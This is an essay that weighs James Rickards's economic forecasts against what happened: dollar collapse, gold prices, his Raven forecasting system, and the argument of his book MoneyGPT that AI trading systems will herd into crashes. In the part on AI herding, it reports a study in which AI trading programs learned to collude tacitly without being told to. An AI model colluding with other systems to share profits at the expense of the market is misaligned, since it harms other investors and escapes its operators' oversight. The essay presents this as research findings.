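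*Sold Out* (2022) starts from the shortages that followed. Rickards blamed supply chains that companies had made cheaper but more fragile, and he wanted democracies to rebuild them among themselves. This is one of his more persuasive diagnoses. But according to the subtitle, broken supply chains, inflation and political instability "Will Sink the Global Economy". In 2023 the shortages eased, inflation fell and the world economy grew by more than 3%.

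### The newsletter business

Rickards also edited *Strategic Intelligence*, an investment newsletter from Agora Financial, a Baltimore company later renamed Paradigm Press. Such companies send free daily e-mails, in this case the *Daily Reckoning*, that mix commentary with advertisements for paid subscriptions. They attract subscribers with a low introductory price, then earn more from renewals and from selling them far more expensive trading services.

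The publisher earns this money when people subscribe, whether or not the forecast that persuaded them comes true. A forecast of collapse by a certain date sells better than one of slow decline, and gives readers a reason to subscribe before that date. Rickards may still believe what he writes. He described the destruction of the dollar to a military audience in 2009, before he had a newsletter to sell.

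His forecast of June 2023 shows how the incentive can work. Rickards announced in the *Daily Reckoning* that the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) would unveil a gold-backed currency on 22 August. According to Modern Diplomacy's *BRICS+ as a substantial and credible alternative to Western hegemony* (2023), he expected it to upset the international monetary system within weeks. Even the gold dealer BullionVault, which reprinted the forecast in *BRICS Gold-Backed Currency Coming in August* (2023), added underneath, "Or so this claim says..." The BRICS summit opened on 22 August but produced no currency. CME Group reported that the five members invited six more countries to join. They also discussed settling more trade in their own currencies, a much smaller change than creating a new one.

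### Other forecasts and their outcomes

In his March 2009 paper, Rickards mentioned hyperinflation only as a possible result of an attack, although later summaries describe him as warning that it was imminent. Without an attack, he thought the most likely outcome was an "L-shaped" slump, in which output and share prices fall and then stay down for years, as they had in Japan. He was right to mock analysts who promised record share prices by the end of 2009, since the Dow Jones index did not pass its old peak until March 2013. But the index had already reached its low two weeks before he spoke, and it finished the year about 60% above that low.

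In January 2012 he said the United States was in a depression that would last until 2014 or longer. *The American Spectator* also reports that he projected a recession in 2014. The economy grew every year from 2010 to 2019.

He was better at predicting what officials would do. He expected a third round of QE in 2012, and the Fed announced one that September. He was also confident that the euro would survive when many hedge funds were betting against it. It did, and by the spring of 2014 it had risen from about $1.30 to almost $1.40, but a year later it was below $1.10.

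His forecast about China is harder to score, partly because he gave no date. China Daily's *Hedge fund* (2010) reported his claim, made at a conference in Hong Kong that March, that China was in the "greatest bubble in history". A fuller report carried by EdgeProp adds that he saw a massive misallocation of wealth and compared the Chinese central bank to a hedge fund that was buying dollars and betting against the yuan. China's economy grew by at least 6% a year until 2019. Its property market began to collapse in 2021, after years of building unneeded homes. Rickards had identified a real weakness, but an investor who acted on his warning in 2010 would have waited 11 years for the collapse.

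Rickards says that he foresaw both the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. Some evidence from the time supports the Brexit claim. Days after the vote, the Gold Survival Guide, a New Zealand newsletter, called his analysis of the weakness in the bookmakers' odds "spot on". He had evidently doubted the odds, which favoured Remain, so this was probably a successful forecast. The newsletter's praise does not cover Trump's victory that November, and Rickards's own claim, made after the election, is not evidence that he predicted it.

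### Gold at $5,500

Rickards calculates his gold price by multiplying a country's money supply by the share he decides gold should back, then dividing by the ounces of gold the country holds. The United States has about 8,000 tonnes, or 257 million ounces. To back 40% of a $2 trillion money supply, that gold would have to be worth $800 billion, or about $3,100 an ounce. Full backing would require a price of about $7,800. Using different measures of money and groups of countries, Rickards got results from $3,000 to $44,000, and he settled on $7,000.

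The result is the price a government would have to set if it returned to a gold standard, not a forecast of what buyers will pay if no government does. No major economy has done so since, so gold's rise to about $5,500 in early 2026 supports his advice more than his calculation. Holmes (2026), in *Brexit at 10 Shows Why Gold May Still Belong in Every Serious Portfolio*, reports that the price had fallen back to near $4,000 by July.

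Readers who bought gold also needed patience. *Currency Wars* appeared two months after gold peaked at about $1,900, and by the end of 2015 the price was below $1,100. From the Carnegie talk to the high of early 2026, gold slightly more than tripled, while the S&P 500 index of American shares rose about fivefold, before dividends.

He was right about one important cause of the rise. Since 2009 he had said governments would buy gold to escape American financial power. After Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year for three years running. But the consequences in his Russian gold scenario did not follow. When gold passed $4,000 in October 2025, the dollar was still the leading reserve currency, and an ounce bought more than 60 barrels of oil, not the 25 in his scenario.

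### The dollar in August 2026

The central forecast of these books is the dollar's collapse. *Currency Wars* called some version of the worst case "almost inevitable", and according to Kovalszky, *The Death of Money* predicted that the dollar would be irrelevant by around 2020. In March 2020, investors worldwide were instead scrambling to get dollars.

In November 2011, a reviewer on Barry Ritholtz's financial blog, who described Rickards as a friend and colleague, made a less dramatic forecast. The reviewer thought foreigners would become less willing to hold dollars, but only slowly, because they had so few alternatives. By Rickards's figures, the dollar's share of world reserves fell from 70% in 2000 to about 60% in early 2012. In 2025 it was about 57%.

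Rickards took much the same view in a *Daily Reckoning* column on 27 August 2026. He wrote that the dollar's position was "not in jeopardy" and that dollar assets would dominate reserves for decades, because no other government bond market is as large and easy to trade in. He had already written in his 2009 paper that no existing currency could displace the dollar and that the others offered too few liquid assets to absorb the world's savings. In 2012 he told the Carnegie Council that China lacked the bond market a reserve currency needs. He used to think that gold or the SDR would replace the dollar, but in the column he mentions neither as a replacement.

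He has also reversed his argument about debt. In 2014 he argued that inflation could not reduce the debt burden because interest rates would rise with it, but in the 2026 column he argues that it can. American debt is about $40 trillion and annual national income about $32.5 trillion, a ratio of 123%. If the government borrows another $2 trillion, debt grows by 5%. If income grows by 6.2% in the same year, the ratio falls to 121.7%. He points out that the ratio fell this way from 119% in 1946 to 31% in 1980, partly because of inflation.

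Rickards expects real growth of only 2% a year, so he concludes that inflation may have to be 4%, which would halve the value of a dollar in about 18 years. By his own figures, 3% would stop the ratio rising. He still tells investors in the column to "assume the worst", by which he now means that the dollar will steadily lose purchasing power while the whole world continues to use it.

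## MoneyGPT, his views on AI and his present work, 2024 to 2026

Rickards was selling AI forecasts years before he warned investors about AI. Around the end of 2016, he and Kevin Massengill, a former US Army Ranger, started Meraglim, with Rickards as chief global strategist. Its product, Raven, was a system for predicting exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices three to six months ahead. On The Investor's Podcast in early 2018, he described Raven as the third generation of a system he had helped build for the CIA to predict terrorist attacks.

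Raven based its forecasts on maps of the factors that might influence an event. To forecast whether the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, for example, experts listed factors such as employment and inflation and drew the links between them. IBM's Watson software then scanned speeches, company filings and Twitter feeds to fill in the map, and the system used Bayes' theorem to update its probabilities as evidence arrived. Rickards called the maps neural networks, but his experts chose the factors by hand, whereas the networks behind today's chatbots learn billions of internal settings from text.

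He hoped to be right 70% to 75% of the time. Three forecasts from the podcast have clear outcomes. President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, as Rickards had predicted, and the Fed raised rates that June, as he and most of the market had expected. But he expected the euro to end the year at about $1.30, and it ended at about $1.15.

When asked whether Raven had a working prototype, Rickards said yes and cited his 2016 predictions about Brexit and Trump, but by his own account he started Meraglim only after the Brexit vote. He also said that after he corrected the polls for oversampling Democrats, Trump was always ahead. If he meant the national polls, the correction made them less accurate, because Hillary Clinton won the popular vote by two percentage points. London Speaker Bureau still advertises his work on AI predictions for financial markets, but his publisher's biography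 does not mention Meraglim.

### The argument of MoneyGPT

Penguin published Rickards's ninth book, *MoneyGPT*, in November 2024. Rickards (2024) argues that the danger of AI is that it will work as its designers intended, rather than that it will malfunction. He predicts that systems built to protect investors from losses will make the losses bigger, and that systems built to stop bank runs will start them.

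He explained the reasoning in a February 2026 interview, published as a transcript by The Singju Post (2026). One person who stands up in a stadium gets a better view, but if everyone stands, nobody sees any better than before. The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that what works for one person will work when everybody does it. Selling early in a panic and buying back at the bottom is a good plan for one investor, but if everyone tries it, there are no buyers. Rickards says this has been true for centuries, and that AI makes the selling faster and removes the person who might have decided to buy.

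The book's main scenario begins when hackers working for hedge-fund traders in Mallorca create a fake video of a Federal Reserve chairman, "Ray Dowell", giving a speech, and post a matching press release on the Fed's website. News services repeat the story and trading systems react within milliseconds. A Chinese cyber unit sees the market falling and adds false sell orders through a hacked bank. By evening, regulators have closed the bank that holds $30 million for a trader called Nick, and Sarah, his trading robot, tells him that only his gold is left.

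This is a poor illustration of the thesis, because the machines in it are not working as intended after criminals have fooled them. A real case also suggests a milder outcome. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. American shares fell about 1% within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to the report, and recovered within minutes when the agency denied it. A better fake might take longer to expose, but the Fed could still deny it the same afternoon.

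Rickards makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass on warnings, but he decided this one was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Rickards writes that Petrov disobeyed launch orders, but nobody had given Petrov any. Rickards also says that none of President Kennedy's advisers urged de-escalation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. The argument holds despite both errors, because a machine that followed Petrov's instructions would have passed the warning on. Four days after the book came out, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

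The book's last big question is whose values AI will promote. Rickards's best example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew black Vikings and an Asian woman as pope. He blames hidden instructions that Google added to users' requests. Google gave a similar explanation, saying it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for cases where that made no sense. Rickards also accuses technology companies of suppressing the truth about COVID, but he himself calls mRNA vaccines "gene-modification therapies", which is false because they do not change anyone's genes.

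Professional reviews of the book are scarce. The Financial Times, in a short notice quoted on the Australian page for *MoneyGPT*, found the main argument convincing and praised the case for limits on what people hand over to AI. On Goodreads, 178 readers gave it an average of about 3.5 out of 5. Several objected to the politics of the fifth chapter, and one made the more useful criticism that many of the disasters depend on weaknesses that existed long before generative AI. That is largely true of hacked order systems and bank runs, but AI might make a real difference to herding.

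### When every fund has the same stop-loss

Rickards (2026) restated that argument in *When the Robots All Sell*, a *Daily Reckoning* column published on 21 October 2026. The column starts with a program that warns a trader when a share has fallen by 2%. The next version sells the share automatically, as a stop-loss order does. Later versions weigh thousands of factors and manage whole portfolios. He expects such systems to act alike because they learn from the same internet pages, receive the same news at the same moment and use the stop-loss limits that standard risk tools recommend. Human traders differ more. Some are cautious and some like to buy what others are selling, so their trades partly cancel out.

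The size of the fall depends on where the funds set their stop-loss limits. Suppose, for example, that 100 funds hold the same shares, the market opens 2% down, and each fund's sale adds 0.1 percentage points to the fall. If every fund has its stop-loss at 2%, all 100 sell and the fall reaches 12%. If instead the first fund sells at 2%, the second at 2.2%, the third at 2.4% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 2.1%, which is not enough to trigger the second, and the selling stops.

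So differences between funds can stop a crash, but only if they are large enough. With limits 0.1 points apart, each sale triggers the next and the market still falls by 12%. With limits 0.2 points apart, the sales still trigger one another if buyers are scarce and each sale moves the price by 0.2 points, and the market falls by 22%. The funds are like the audience in the theatre example from Rickards's 2010 interview, but here a regulator could measure both the limits and the effect of a sale on prices.

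### Do AI traders herd?

The Bank of England warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It is unclear how close markets are to that point. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked much of the data.

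Rickards told his February interviewer that AI now makes most of the decisions, and pointed out that computers handle more than 95% of trading on the New York Stock Exchange. But matching a buyer with a seller is different from deciding whether either should trade. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered everything from fraud checks to customer service, and the share has probably risen since, but the result doesn't support his claim that AI makes most decisions.

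Experiments give him mixed support. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to trade less aggressively and share the profits, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. That fits Rickards's point that machines can act together without a plan, but these programs colluded rather than panicked.

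Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, reported results less favourable to Rickards in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated a classic herding experiment, using language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models mostly relied on their own clues and herded less than people, who often ignore theirs and follow the crowd. However, the models could be led to herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit.

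This is good evidence against the idea that AI traders are especially prone to copy each other, but weaker evidence against Rickards, whose mechanism does not depend on copying. The traders in the experiment receive different clues. If 100 funds receive the same clue and apply the same rule, they will all sell even if each ignores the others.

Rickards accepts that a mix of cautious, trend-following and contrarian robots might keep a market roughly stable, but says that today's systems lack that variety. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira told language models to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers in a simulated stock market, and they kept to their roles. Variety is therefore possible if firms choose it, and that choice depends more on risk managers than on AI.

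### Brakes for a falling market

American exchanges already stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and they close for the day at 20%. Rickards thinks these circuit breakers no longer work, because they were meant to give people time to talk and machines don't talk. The crash of 6 May 2010 suggests otherwise. Automated selling drove share futures down within minutes before the Chicago exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. According to the two US market regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause and prices then began to recover.

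His alternative is to "tap the brakes", like a driver on ice. After the market fell by a certain amount, the exchange would carry out only half of each sell order and queue the rest, and after a further fall it would carry out only a tenth. In the example of 100 funds with the same stop-loss, halving the orders means the market would at first fall 7% instead of 12%. The other half would still be waiting, so the method gains time, like a circuit breaker, and someone still has to buy in that time. Traders could also defeat it by placing sell orders for twice the amount they want to sell.

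### April 2025 and autumn 2026

In January 2025 Rickards's newsletter publisher put a date on the book's warning. In a press release carried by The Manila Times (2025), it named 11 April 2025 as a critical date on which an "AI Doom Loop" could set off a historic collapse. The publisher warned that shares might fall 20% in two hours and then another 20%. However, the exchanges would have closed after the first 20% fall. The publisher also warned that even checking accounts were at "extreme risk", but the robot in Rickards's own scenario reminds Nick that the government insures deposits up to $250,000.

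The S&P 500 did fall by about 12% in the four trading days to 8 April, after President Trump announced new tariffs. It rose by 1.8% on 11 April and was at a record high by the end of June. Somebody who sold in January because of the press release would have avoided the April fall, but the forecast did not mention tariffs as a cause.

His warnings of an AI bubble have done better. In *Tech Bros Run the Marxist Playbook*, Rickards (2026) wrote in July that the bubble could burst for many reasons, including young people losing interest in AI. On 23 September, in *The Real AI Threat*, Rickards (2026) described the leading AI companies' valuations as "almost certainly in bubble territory". He advised readers to hold fewer of the shares but not to bet against them, since a bubble can last longer than expected.

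The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record in October, then fell 5.5% on 5 November alone, leaving it about 12% below the peak. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. By December, readers who had followed his September advice had good reason to be pleased, though a fall of this size is not enough to show whether AI shares were in a bubble.

Nothing so far ties the fall to automated herding. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. The pace of the fall does not fit herding well either. A chain of stop-losses would do its damage in hours, but on 4 December the Nasdaq was only about 0.5% lower than at the close on 5 November.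 Similar programs may have made the worst day worse, but regulators would need records of which systems sold and why to find out.

### Rogue AI, regulation and China

In the September column, Rickards singles out two threats: China's use of AI to attack the United States, and "rogue AI models" that attack on their own. A few paragraphs later he calls warnings about rogue AI "panicked propaganda". The warnings he mocks include gangs of AI programs that shut down the power grid and loot banks. These would not require superintelligence, so he does not seem to be dismissing only superintelligence while treating lesser rogue systems as dangerous. He ends the column by presenting China as the real enemy.

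Rickards attributes the warnings to the companies' interests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay on the dangers, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from the company with a public warning. Rickards suspects a "psyop" because several insiders were making the same points at once. He argues that safety rules are expensive and would therefore protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller rivals just as both prepare to sell shares to the public. His colleague Sharp (2026) had made much the same case in the *Daily Reckoning* 12 days earlier, in *AI Leaders' Devious Plan*. But people can make the same points without a psyop, as Rickards and Sharp apparently did, and researchers may agree because they have seen the same evidence.

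The economic point is sound. A $50 million compliance cost is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $100 million. But lawmakers can deal with this by exempting small firms, as California did in its 2025 law on frontier AI, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A company may also profit from a warning that is true, so Rickards needs an argument about AI itself to show that the danger is small.

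Rickards's view of AI regulation is unclear. In July he compared AI companies to a gold mine that keeps the gold and dumps its cyanide in the river, which is a textbook case for regulation. In September he wrote that AI "needs guardrails" but praised Trump for resisting more regulation. He also has a personal grievance against AI companies, which he says trained their models on his nine books. He says only Anthropic offered to pay him, $37,000 for some of the books. By late July he had not received the money.

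Rickards says that Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, but he misstates the purpose. The method passes on a stronger model's abilities and has little to do with processing speed. He also says, without giving a source, that China used Anthropic's Claude to locate US Navy ships from photographs, satellite images and transponder signals, and passed the positions to Iran, whose missiles missed. He infers that the United States destroyed a Chinese satellite that was lost days later, but his only evidence is the timing.

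### Can AI find anything new?

Rickards argues that superintelligence is impossible because nobody can program abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation from incomplete clues, as a detective does. In *MoneyGPT* he takes this argument from the computer scientist Erik Larson, who wrote that without a theory of abduction, which nobody has "yet", we are not on a path to human-level AI. By September 2026 Rickards had strengthened this to "can never be achieved". In October he said "may never", though he added that the money spent on trying would be wasted.

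"No theory yet" does not imply "never", and AI does not always need a theory. Programs have learned from examples to recognise faces and translate jokes, though nobody has written down complete rules for either.

In the October column, Rickards adds an argument from his collaborator William Dembski, a mathematician best known for defending intelligent design. If a prize is in one of a million boxes and you may open only one, a blind guess succeeds one time in a million. Some search methods do better, but the average success rate across all possible methods is still one in a million, so at most one in 500,000 of them can succeed half the time. Anyone who has such a method must have had information about where to look. Rickards concludes that AI only rearranges what people already know or what they slip into the question.

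The mathematics is right, but it implies only that a good search needs knowledge of the problem, not that someone must already have looked in the box. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. As Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they prove that no short recipe of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain sum over the entries of a square table of numbers. A day later OpenAI released a proof that the work needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables grows as n to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Maier in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The models could not have copied the 9/4 result from the literature.

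Rickards can't easily dismiss a computer's proof on the ground that the axioms already contain the theorem, because the same is true of human proofs, and he holds that humans do create new information. A better reply would be that in mathematics a computer can check each step, so a program can make millions of bad guesses without harm. A detective, or a central banker in a panic, has no such checker and may get only one guess. That is a fair reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to markets, but not to conclude that it never can. Finding a proof also takes informed guesses about what to try, which is close to how he describes abduction in *MoneyGPT*.

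### His present work

Rickards was still writing newsletters in autumn 2026. Penguin Random House describes him as editor of *Strategic Intelligence*, and Daily Reckoning's *Editors* page lists him first. Paradigm Press also called him its chief global macro strategist in 2025. In the February interview, he said he teaches financial warfare at the US Army War College. Although the interview was about *MoneyGPT*, he thought a monetary crisis was more likely than an AI crash and expected it to come sooner. For either event, he repeated his usual advice to keep 10% in physical gold.
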